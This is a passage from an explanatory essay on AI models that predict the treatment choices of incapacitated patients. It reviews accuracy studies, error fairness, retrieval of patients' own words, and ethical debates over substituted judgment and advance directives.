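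A predictor trained on these answers would learn the misunderstanding along with the preference, and its measured accuracy would be just as high. It would be better to explain the survival figures to Ruth before collecting the choices used to train a model. Those choices would be closer to what a proxy needs, even if they were harder to predict.

### What a small study can show

Suppose researchers put 12 people's records into a language model's prompt and have it predict five treatment choices for each person. The model gets 48 of the 60 right, or 80 percent (these numbers are invented).

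Twelve people are too few to show how well the model would do in general. Even if the 60 predictions were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 68 to 88 percent. They aren't fully independent, because a model that is wrong about someone will probably get several of that person's answers wrong.

How much the model improves on guessing the more popular option also depends on how often that guess is right. If it was right half the time, the model avoided 60 percent of the mistakes that guessing would have produced. If it was right three-quarters of the time, the model avoided only 20 percent.

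If the model is meant to advise human proxies, researchers should also test how well the proxies predict the person's choices with its help. A wife may ignore even accurate predictions because she trusts her own view of her husband.

The predictions also depend on what information the model is given about the person. Most of the dialysis patients who put comfort first still wanted CPR, so a model couldn't reliably infer their choices from their ratings of values alone. Past choices show directly how a person applies their values, so including examples of them should improve the predictions.

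### Twenty decisions about kidneys

Examples in the prompt don't always help, though. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used existing data from 132 people, who had each chosen 40 times which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on the patients' age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers showed eight language models 20 of a person's choices and had them predict the other 20. For comparison, they trained two much smaller kinds of model on the same 20 choices, separately for each person.

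One model was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, such as whether a patient is over 50. The other was a small neural network. In a second version of the task, people could also choose to flip a coin.

| Method | Correct, two options | Correct, with coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, no examples | 54–64% | 41–52% |
| Language models, 20 examples | 51–64% | 43–54% |
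| Decision tree for each person | 77% | 71% |
| Small neural network for each person | 82% | 76% |

With two options, the examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 58 to 64 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 61 to 57 and DeepSeek-V3's from 60 to 54. The small models did well with the same 20 choices, so the choices contained enough information, but these language models didn't use it well.

In a further experiment, Dickerson and colleagues combined 30 choices from each of the 132 people and fine-tuned four open language models on them. Accuracy on the remaining choices rose from 54–58 percent to 69–77 percent. The training examples described the task and the two patients but not the person choosing, so the models were learning what people in general would do. This suggests that before fine-tuning, the models had failed to capture these general patterns, which are more basic than individual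 differences.

A decision tree trained on everyone's combined choices reached 78 percent accuracy, slightly more than the trees trained on one person each. The neural networks trained on individuals reached 82 percent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments tested different numbers of choices, but personal data seem to have added about five percentage points to what a model could learn from other people. Most of the networks' accuracy probably came from patterns that people share.

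A small neural network suits the kidney task because three variables describe each patient completely. It is less suited to Ruth's proxy, because decisions about pneumonia and gardens have no fixed list of variables and a small network can't read the reasons in her record. The language models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn more from examples. Still, anyone selling a prompted model as a personal predictor should have to show that the person's data improve its predictions.

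GPT-4 did better with choices between treatments. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in a few listed features. GPT-4 predicted about 70 percent of choices correctly. In one version, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten and then levelled off. Predictions were more accurate when the options differed more obviously.

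That figure may also reflect preferences most people share more than an ability to predict individual choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* notes that the 70 percent came from data in which preferences were similar, and that it remained unclear whether GPT-4 could predict individual choices when preferences varied. If nearly everyone weighs survival against side effects in the same way, a model that has learned only the average preference will still predict most individuals' choices correctly.

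### Models that don't hesitate

A good predictor should reflect that people sometimes have no preference between two options. When the kidney task offered a coin flip as an option, people used it across most scenarios, while the language models rarely did. Other wordings of that option, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

Fine-tuning made the models choose the coin more often, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

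A proxy who learns that Ruth would probably have been torn can pay more attention to the medical details or to how she seems now. A confident prediction of "no ventilator" discourages the proxy from doing so. A model could report a probability instead, but that probability also needs testing. The model should be right in about 70 percent of the cases where it reports 70 percent confidence, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is.

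### Interviews, digital twins and the second correction

The best-known results for models of individuals come from outside medicine. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. For each person, they put the transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model predict the person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes.

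In this study, the models matched 68.85 percent of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25 percent of their own earlier answers. Earp and colleagues cite the study as showing an accuracy of about 85 percent, but that number is the first figure divided by the second.

Dividing is sensible because no model can reliably predict Ruth's answer to a question she answers differently every fortnight, and it would be unfair to count all the misses against the model. Models given only demographic information scored 0.71 on the same measure, so the interviews helped considerably. But a proxy who wants to know how often the model will match Ruth's answer needs the undivided figure, which is 69 percent.

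The ratio also slightly overstates how well the model does, because a predictor can score higher than a person's own consistency. Suppose again that people have settled views on yes-or-no questions but misreport them one time in ten. They would repeat their own answers 82 percent of the time, but a model that always gave their settled view would match 90 percent of their answers.

Applying these invented error rates to the Swiss predictor shows how much the choice of correction matters:

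| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | none | 70.6% |
| Divided by people's own consistency | 70.6 ÷ 82 | 86% |
| Majority guess divided the same way | 65.2 ÷ 82 | 80% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | (70.6 − 65.2) ÷ (90 − 65.2) | 22% |

The last row is more informative than the 86 percent figure, which is accurate, because it allows for people's inconsistency without giving the model credit for guessing the popular answer. On these assumptions, the model achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing the popular answer.

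Later work has found weaker results for individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, gave language models extensive survey data about particular people and compared the answers of these "digital twins" with the people's own answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the two was about 0.2. The personal data made the twins better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but barely better at predicting anyone's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did.

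Some of the disagreement with Park and colleagues comes from the measures, and some from the questions. A model can match many survey answers just by knowing which answers are common, but this doesn't raise a correlation across individuals. A two-hour interview about someone's life and opinions also covers many of the topics in a survey of social attitudes. The 25 dilemmas in Su and colleagues' study were further from what people had discussed, and an hour's interview did not improve the predictions.

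None of these studies tested predictions of where a person with dementia would want to live or how they would want to spend their days. A model might predict a person's choices about their home and garden better than their choices about ventilators, because they have decades of experience of living at home and often none of intensive care, but this is a guess.

### Why nobody has tested a predictor after decline

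All these studies compared predictions with answers from people who could still give them. No study has tested whether a model made from Ruth at 70 gives the right advice when she is 78, though this is what a proxy would most like to know. Earp and colleagues explain why testing this is so difficult.

Once Ruth has lost capacity, researchers can't ask her what she would have chosen with it. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, they can't ask her later either. If she recovers, as some people do from delirium, the illness may have changed the answer she would give. The same problem affects every way of guessing a patient's wishes, including asking their spouse.

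A study would also have to settle what counts as a correct prediction, because the same model could pass by one standard and fail by another. Suppose the model predicts that Ruth would accept a breathing mask, and at 78 she pulls it off. Under substituted judgment, the model should predict what she would choose if she could understand her situation, so pulling off the mask doesn't prove it wrong. Someone who agrees with Dresser would care more about whether the mask distressed her, and would want the model to predict that.

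Even with an agreed target, the study would take years. Researchers would need to recruit many healthy people for each one who later lost capacity and faced a relevant decision. By then, the model they tested would be out of date. They could preserve the records and run newer models on them, as long as nobody added information from after the decline.

Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. A model would predict their choices using only earlier data, and researchers would compare its predictions with what each person said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering it. Another partial test would be to store predictions about healthy older people and ask them the same questions four years later. Both tests would show how quickly a model's predictions become less accurate, but not how advanced dementia affects someone's wishes.

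Ruth can at least test her own model while she has capacity. She could answer 40 scenarios, let the model learn from 20, and see how many of her other 20 answers it predicts correctly before she reads its explanations. If it got 16 right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Despite that wide range, the four mistakes would be worth discussing with her. They might show that the model had failed to distinguish a few days on a machine from a few months.

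### Who bears the errors

Accuracy scores weight every mistake equally, although people consider some mistakes worse than others. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly recommending a do-not-resuscitate order is worse than wrongly recommending treatment, because relatives and doctors can still review a treatment but can't reverse a death.

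In the Swiss data, about 652 of every 1,000 people want CPR and 348 don't, so always attempting CPR would give 348 people unwanted treatment. A model that is 70.6 percent accurate would be wrong about only 294 people, but some of those errors could mean withholding CPR from people who want it. With one such model, 100 people who want CPR might not get it and 194 might get it against their wishes. With another, those numbers might be 20 and 274.

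If withholding CPR from someone who wants it is twice as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't, the first model does more harm than the simple policy (100 × 2 + 194 = 394, compared with 348) and the second does less (20 × 2 + 274 = 314), although the two models are equally accurate. CPR has a low success rate, so most of the people who missed it would have died anyway, and "twice as bad" may be too high or too low. The ratio should be much higher for a ventilator that would probably get Ruth through pneumonia. Ahmad suggests training models with a heavier penalty for wrongly withholding treatment, but someone would have to choose the penalty.

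Mistakes can also be concentrated in particular groups. Suppose a hospital serves 900 people from a majority, of whom 60 percent would refuse CPR in advanced dementia, and 100 from a minority, of whom 30 percent would. A model that always predicts refusal is right about 570 of the 1,000. It is right about 60 percent of the majority but only 30 percent of the minority, and it would deny CPR to 70 minority patients who wanted it. Predicting treatment for the minority instead would raise overall accuracy only from 57 to 61 percent, so developers who looked only at that number might not bother to make the change.

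Predicting choices from group membership creates its own problems. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. Ahmad attributes this to both historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on hospital records would treat being Black as evidence of wanting resuscitation. That inference would be correct for some patients, but for others it would repeat a hospital's failure to ask what they wanted. Forcing the model to recommend these orders at the same rate for every group wouldn't solve the problem, because it would override real differences in what patients want.

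Personal data should help, since a clear statement from the patient makes group membership much less relevant. But it may not help everyone equally. Peng, Gui and colleagues found that their digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that the Swiss survey may also underrepresent particularly vulnerable people, because not everyone enrols, stays in the study or answers every question.

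Ahmad's analysis is conceptual and includes no error rates. To find out whether a predictor treats groups differently, researchers would need to report both kinds of mistake and the majority guess for each group. The Singapore and kidney studies, with 15 and 132 participants, are far too small for that.

Earp and colleagues point out that people without a suitable proxy have the most to gain from a predictor but are also especially vulnerable to its misuse. A wife might say that a prediction doesn't sound like her husband, but if the model is wrong about Ruth, the people at her bedside may have no reason to doubt it.

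## Should the proxy act on a prediction or on the person's own words?

Suppose a model of Ruth estimates a 75 percent chance that she would accept a few days on a ventilator. The files it was trained on also contain half a dozen remarks she made about machines, hospitals and dying. Her proxy could act on the prediction, or read the remarks and work out what they imply.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper on extending predictors to children, divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided with capacity and the moral claim that the proxy ought to decide the same way. Better predictions help only with the factual question. They can't show whether a correct guess has the same authority as a choice the patient made.

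### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor (a "P4") fails whatever the patient's data contain:

1. A P4 should predict accurately and should base its prediction on the patient's own values. The second requirement distinguishes it from a predictor that uses demographics.
2. The patient's emails, messages and medical records either contain evidence of values that bear on the decision, or they don't.
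3. If they do, people can examine that evidence directly, so the P4 is unnecessary.
4. If they don't, the model falls back on patterns it learned from other people. Even a correct answer then doesn't rest on the patient's values, so the P4 is unhelpful.

Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, in a long exchange with a close friend about a right-to-die case, she wrote that she could think of nothing worse than this. A model fine-tuned on her messages might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support. But her family would learn more by reading the message itself, including how recent it was, who she was writing to and whether she was joking.

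In another version, Alice spent years repeating her church's view that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. She recently confided doubts to a friend but still told her family what they expected to hear. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce whatever appears most often in its training data, so it would probably give the church's view.

If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model would still produce an answer, and nobody could tell from reading it that it was based on other people. An answer in her style, such as "please just let me go", would be especially misleading, as well as upsetting for her family. Software could rewrite it in a neutral tone, but that wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

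These are good objections to fine-tuning a model on someone's whole archive, but they are weaker against a prompted model, which can read and quote dated passages. Marchegiani doubts that years of messages would fit into a prompt, but Ruth's values history, her page about the garden and a few interview transcripts would fit easily.

### Can a model infer a new choice from clues?

The third step doesn't always hold. Marchegiani counts attitudes to risk and religious values as relevant evidence, so the evidence may range from an explicit refusal to a few hints. When there are only hints, even someone who reads them directly has to infer a choice from them, as a close friend might.

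Rzepiński and colleagues consider such inferences logically invalid and want certainty that a decision matches the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that few medical decisions rest on certainty, and that human proxies can't offer it either. Their reply seems right, and simple arithmetic shows how weak clues can combine into stronger evidence.

Suppose that, before considering her record, Ruth is equally likely to accept or refuse a short time on a ventilator. Her record contains three clues: she was in no hurry to die, she chose a painful operation at 66, and she once urged a neighbour to try one more treatment. Suppose also that each clue is twice as common among people who would accept as among people who would refuse. If the clues are independent, the odds that she would accept are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent, although none of them involves a ventilator. If all three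 reflect only the same cheerful temperament, they count as one clue, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

The figure "twice as common" has to come from data about other people. A friend who uses the operation to guess what Ruth would want about the ventilator also relies on a general belief about how people who accept one treatment feel about another. So an inference from clues combines facts about Ruth with patterns in the population, and Marchegiani's third and fourth steps are less separate than they look. These general beliefs can be wrong. Many friends would have guessed that dialysis patients who put comfort first would refuse CPR, but most of those patients wanted it. A model with good survey data might have avoided that mistake.

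None of this helps if the model has no clues. A proxy can check for that by running the model again without Ruth's record, or with a stranger's record in its place. If the model still gives 75 percent, the prediction didn't depend on her record. Removing one entry at a time would show which entries affect the answer. These checks are easy with a prompted model, but a fine-tuned one would need retraining for each check.

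Earp and colleagues suggest that a model could also give reasons for its prediction, such as an email in which a man, saddened by a friend's father's stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. People could then judge how relevant the email was. But a language model can cite a passage that had little effect on its answer, so the proxy should run the prediction again without the email and see whether it changes.

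Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. Even if a P4 were more accurate than human proxies, Marchegiani would want to compare it with a system that finds relevant passages and makes no prediction. The P4 would probably have to be much more accurate to justify being harder to check.

### Retrieving the person's words

Marchegiani calls this alternative the Patient Preference Retriever. It divides the patient's archive into passages and keeps the date and source of each. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. When a clinician asks about a treatment, a language model rewrites the question as two statements, one accepting the treatment and one refusing it. The system returns the passages closest in meaning to each statement, word for word, with links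 to the originals. The family and clinicians then weigh the passages.

In the sample output for Alice, the evidence against treatment includes her registration as an organ donor and an email about not wanting to live "hooked up to machines". The evidence for treatment includes a remark that her faith matters to her and a message about not wanting to leave her children alone. The classifications of the donor registration and the remark about faith are guesses, because many organ donors want doctors to try everything first, and religious people disagree about life support. The retriever therefore does some of the interpreting that Marchegiani wants to leave to humans.

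A search of Ruth's record for her views on a few days of ventilation might produce something like this:

| Ruth's words | Likely result | What her proxy would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Being kept going by machines for months with no way back" | Against | Whether she objects to a few days |
| "Quality, but I'm in no hurry to go" | For | How good her life would have to be |
| "I like being needed" | Not found | Whether the garden gives her a reason to recover |

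The third remark may matter as much as the others, but it has nothing to do with machines or illness, so a search based on similar meaning could easily miss it. Marchegiani concedes that the search may miss things and would warn users. Marchegiani also mentions another possible design, in which a language model reads every passage. That might do better. The retriever is still a proposal, without test results.

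Verbatim passages also expose more private information than a prediction does. A search for Alice's views on life support could reveal an affair, or something a friend told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the results first. Ruth could reduce the risk by limiting the search to material she had approved as part of her record.

The family has to resolve any conflict between the passages. Marchegiani considers this a strength because a single confident answer would hide the disagreement. But Ruth has no family, so a doctor, guardian or independent advocate who has never met her would have to weigh the passages. That person might fill the gaps with their own views about dementia, just as a model fills them with population patterns.

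The retriever would still give a stranger something to start from, and studies have found that living wills help emergency doctors who don't know the patient. It would also show where Ruth had left no guidance. But a list of passages is little use if nobody has time to read them. An AI proxy could add a provisional conclusion beneath the passages it relied on, so that whoever signs the decision can act quickly and still see the evidence.

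### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ruth would have accepted the ventilator, but bases this partly on her age and birthplace. Some critics think a proxy who relies on the prediction still fails to respect her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes the strongest version of this view, that a proxy may use only reasons, values and evidence the patient would have taken into account.

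Defenders of predictors reply that this confuses evidence with reasons. The town where someone was born correlates with what they choose, but nobody is claiming that it is a reason to want a ventilator or that it determined Ruth's choice. They add that the ventilator affects how Ruth's life goes, but her proxy's reasoning for choosing it doesn't.

One example is a patient who didn't want her birthplace used to predict which treatment she would choose, although using it would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55 to 75 percent. Her proxy has to choose between a better chance of giving her the treatment she wants and following her wish about how others should decide. Defenders of prediction think getting the right treatment usually matters more, but they allow exceptions when people feel strongly about how the decision is made.

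Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, is convinced by Jardas and colleagues' defence of predictors against a range of such objections, but raises another. People have preferences about how others work out what they want, and using a predictor may go against those preferences. Mainz treats this as one reason against using a predictor, which other reasons might outweigh.

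Earp and colleagues' original proposal tries to accommodate such preferences by having the model also predict them and how strongly the patient holds them. But it would be odd to rely on a model's guess about whether Ruth would mind relying on the model, when someone can ask her while she has capacity.

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that giving patients the treatment they would have chosen is not the same as respecting their autonomy. Annoni thinks that extending autonomy beyond decisions people make themselves creates problems elsewhere in medicine. If matching someone's presumed values were enough to respect their autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on the grounds that the patient would probably approve.

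Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that competent patients can choose for themselves, and deceiving them undermines that choice. When a patient can no longer choose, following their earlier values respects their autonomy more than ignoring those values would. Earp and colleagues describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum. They argue that if it required explicit consent to each act at the time, even advance directives would not meet that requirement.

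That answers the placebo example, but it doesn't make a prediction equivalent to a directive. According to Marchegiani, Annoni later insisted that the patient must have expressed the preference through "some specific act of self-determination". Ruth performs such an act when she signs an instruction. A model's correct guess about what she would have signed involves no such act by her, though it may still be the best evidence her proxy has.

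*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests that people disagree about this because they understand autonomy differently. For doctors who understand it as making one's own decisions, neither a prediction nor a relative's guess adds anything, but an accurate prediction can help for those who understand it as having decisions fit one's own values.

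Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, suggests that predictors could still honour a patient's identity and make decisions less distressing for relatives. Ruth has no relatives, so only the first benefit would apply to her.

### Predictions about best interests

Predictors may be less controversial when a proxy decides by the person's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictors could be valuable here even if a very strong version of the complaint about impersonal information is granted. Predictors could make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, especially in intensive care, where such decisions are common. Weissglass and colleagues call this a "safe harbour" in which developers could resolve technical questions before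 trying more contentious uses.

This is plausible because one way to judge a patient's best interests is to ask what a reasonable person would prefer in the same circumstances, and data about other people are relevant to that. But what most people say they would choose can be poor evidence of what would be good for Ruth, because healthy people often underestimate how well they would adapt to illness. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, expect that a "successful" predictor would reproduce such mistakes.

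To judge Ruth's best interests, it would be more useful to predict how patients like her fare after a few days on a ventilator. The model could estimate how many get home, how many are more confused afterwards, and how distressed they are during treatment. Her proxy could then compare those estimates with her record. In England, both the estimates and the record would be part of the best-interests judgment.

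### Drafts that the person approves

While Ruth still has capacity, a model could use its predictions to draft answers for her to correct. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with the idea that a predictor could "auto-fill" a directive, which the person would edit or approve. *Beyond presumed autonomy* (Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, 2025) proposes a similar AI-assisted living will.

Suppose the model drafts, "Ruth would refuse a feeding tube in advanced dementia because she is afraid of machines." Ruth agrees with the refusal but changes the reason to "I don't want my life to end that way, happy or not." A proxy acting on the original prediction would have correctly refused the tube, but might have accepted one if doctors found a way to make it less frightening. Her correction prevents that mistake and also answers the objection about relying on reasons that aren't hers.

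Once Ruth approves a drafted sentence, her proxy has her decision rather than a prediction of it. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, quoted in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs a will is likewise deciding where their money goes, not reporting where they would probably like it to go. It doesn't matter that software wrote the first version of Ruth's sentence, just as it doesn't matter that a solicitor drafted the will.

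An approved draft also meets Annoni's and Dworkin's requirements, respectively that there be an act of self-determination and that the person actually decided about the situation. Under US law, the draft could count as a health-care instruction, which a prediction alone can't.

Drafting could also settle what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should look for treatments that fit the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would choose something else. For example, it shouldn't predict that someone would refuse a drip merely because they have a morbid fear of needles. That is sensible, but the model then has to distinguish deep wishes from mere fears. Ruth can do this herself if she sees the draft while she is still competent.

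All of this depends on Ruth having considered the draft. Suppose the model writes 40 answers and gets 70 percent of them right. If she reads carefully and corrects nine of the 12 mistakes, three remain. If she approves everything in ten minutes, all 12 remain, now with her signature. The record would then be more dangerous than the predictions, because a proxy that would question a prediction has much less reason to question her decision. The risk is real, since participants who tested ACPAgent accepted nearly half of the recommendations that contradicted a choice they had just made.

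It would be safer for Ruth to answer each question before she sees the draft, and then discuss any differences. She should give her reason in her own words and review only a few answers at a time. Any draft she hasn't considered should stay in the file, labeled as a prediction.

She could also authorise predictions in advance by writing, "Where I've left no instruction, follow the model." That is a real decision to delegate, much like giving a relative leeway. Before making it, she should see some of the model's mistakes.

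### Is the effort better spent on directives?

Funer and Hempeler worry that enthusiasm for predictors will draw effort away from advance care planning, though they don't oppose predictors. They rank the patient's expressed wishes first among the grounds for a proxy's decision, then wishes that others infer from the patient's values and earlier choices, and then the patient's best interests. Predictors belong to the second group, however accurate they become. An expressed wish ranks higher because it is more direct evidence of what the patient wants and because the patient meant it to guide others.

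Funer and Hempeler would rather see AI help people write better directives. It could explain treatments in simpler language, point out contradictions, simulate possible futures, or prompt a doctor to start the conversation. A predictor could also help. One existing design shows users what percentage of similar people would want CPR if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were above a certain level, so they can consider whether they agree. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that such tools may also nudge people, oversimplify hard choices or produce fabricated information.

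Another critic, Mertes, compares a directive to "a simple hammer" that would do the job more efficiently than a predictor. Earp and colleagues reply that health systems have spent decades promoting directives, with low uptake and little evidence of better care. This is a fair argument for developing predictors for people who will never write a directive, but a poor reason to train a model instead of writing a directive when the person is willing to write one.

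Marchegiani similarly argues that instead of training a predictor on a patient's answers to treatment questions, people could read the answers directly, or the patient could spend the time on a directive. This is convincing for decisions Ruth can foresee, such as whether to treat pneumonia or use a feeding tube, because she can spend an hour making those decisions instead of providing evidence for a guess. But her answers can't cover everything, and a model might use them to estimate what she would want in a situation nobody had raised. She can write a directive and also let a model use her answers, as long as the foreseeable decisions come first.

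### When advice becomes binding

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry most about what happens if predictors work well. They describe a mother who has been on a ventilator for almost a week and whose kidneys are starting to fail. Suppose her children think dialysis won't help her, but the algorithm predicts she would want it. The children may have seen her quality of life decline in ways that her cheerful posts from three years ago don't reflect. Because US courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, her doctors might feel obliged to follow the prediction. People who are exhausted and unsure are also tempted to accept a clear answer.

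Earp and colleagues reply that the predictor should be optional and that humans should remain responsible for the decision. Relatives who don't want to argue with a prediction could choose not to see it. Disagreeing with it might be useful if it led relatives to explain their reasons and notice that they were acting on their own wishes. But an anonymous reviewer of their paper pointed out that families may feel obliged to use even an optional tool, especially if staff are upset when families depart from it. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and recommend small trials that measure the pressure to defer.

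Such a trial should include some predictions that the researchers know are wrong. Volunteers with capacity could record their choices privately. Their proxies would then see either a correct or an incorrect prediction before guessing those choices. If proxies followed the incorrect predictions nearly as often as the correct ones, the human signature would provide little protection.

How binding a prediction is also depends on the rules for using it. Annette Rid and David Wendler described three ways to use one: as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that applies unless the human proxy objects, or as a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicts with the patient's values. In a survey published in 2016, Wendler and colleagues asked people about a predictor that would make proxies more accurate. Of the respondents, 54 percent wanted their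 families to receive its prediction, 18 percent wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7 percent wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. Fifteen percent didn't want anyone to use it.

For Ruth, a weak default would work like a strong one, because she has no family to object. Earp and colleagues want institutional safeguards for patients in her position. Ruth could also write one herself: "Don't withhold treatment that would probably get me home just because a model predicts I'd refuse it." This instruction could save her life if the prediction was wrong, though she might spend a few unwanted days on a ventilator if it was right.
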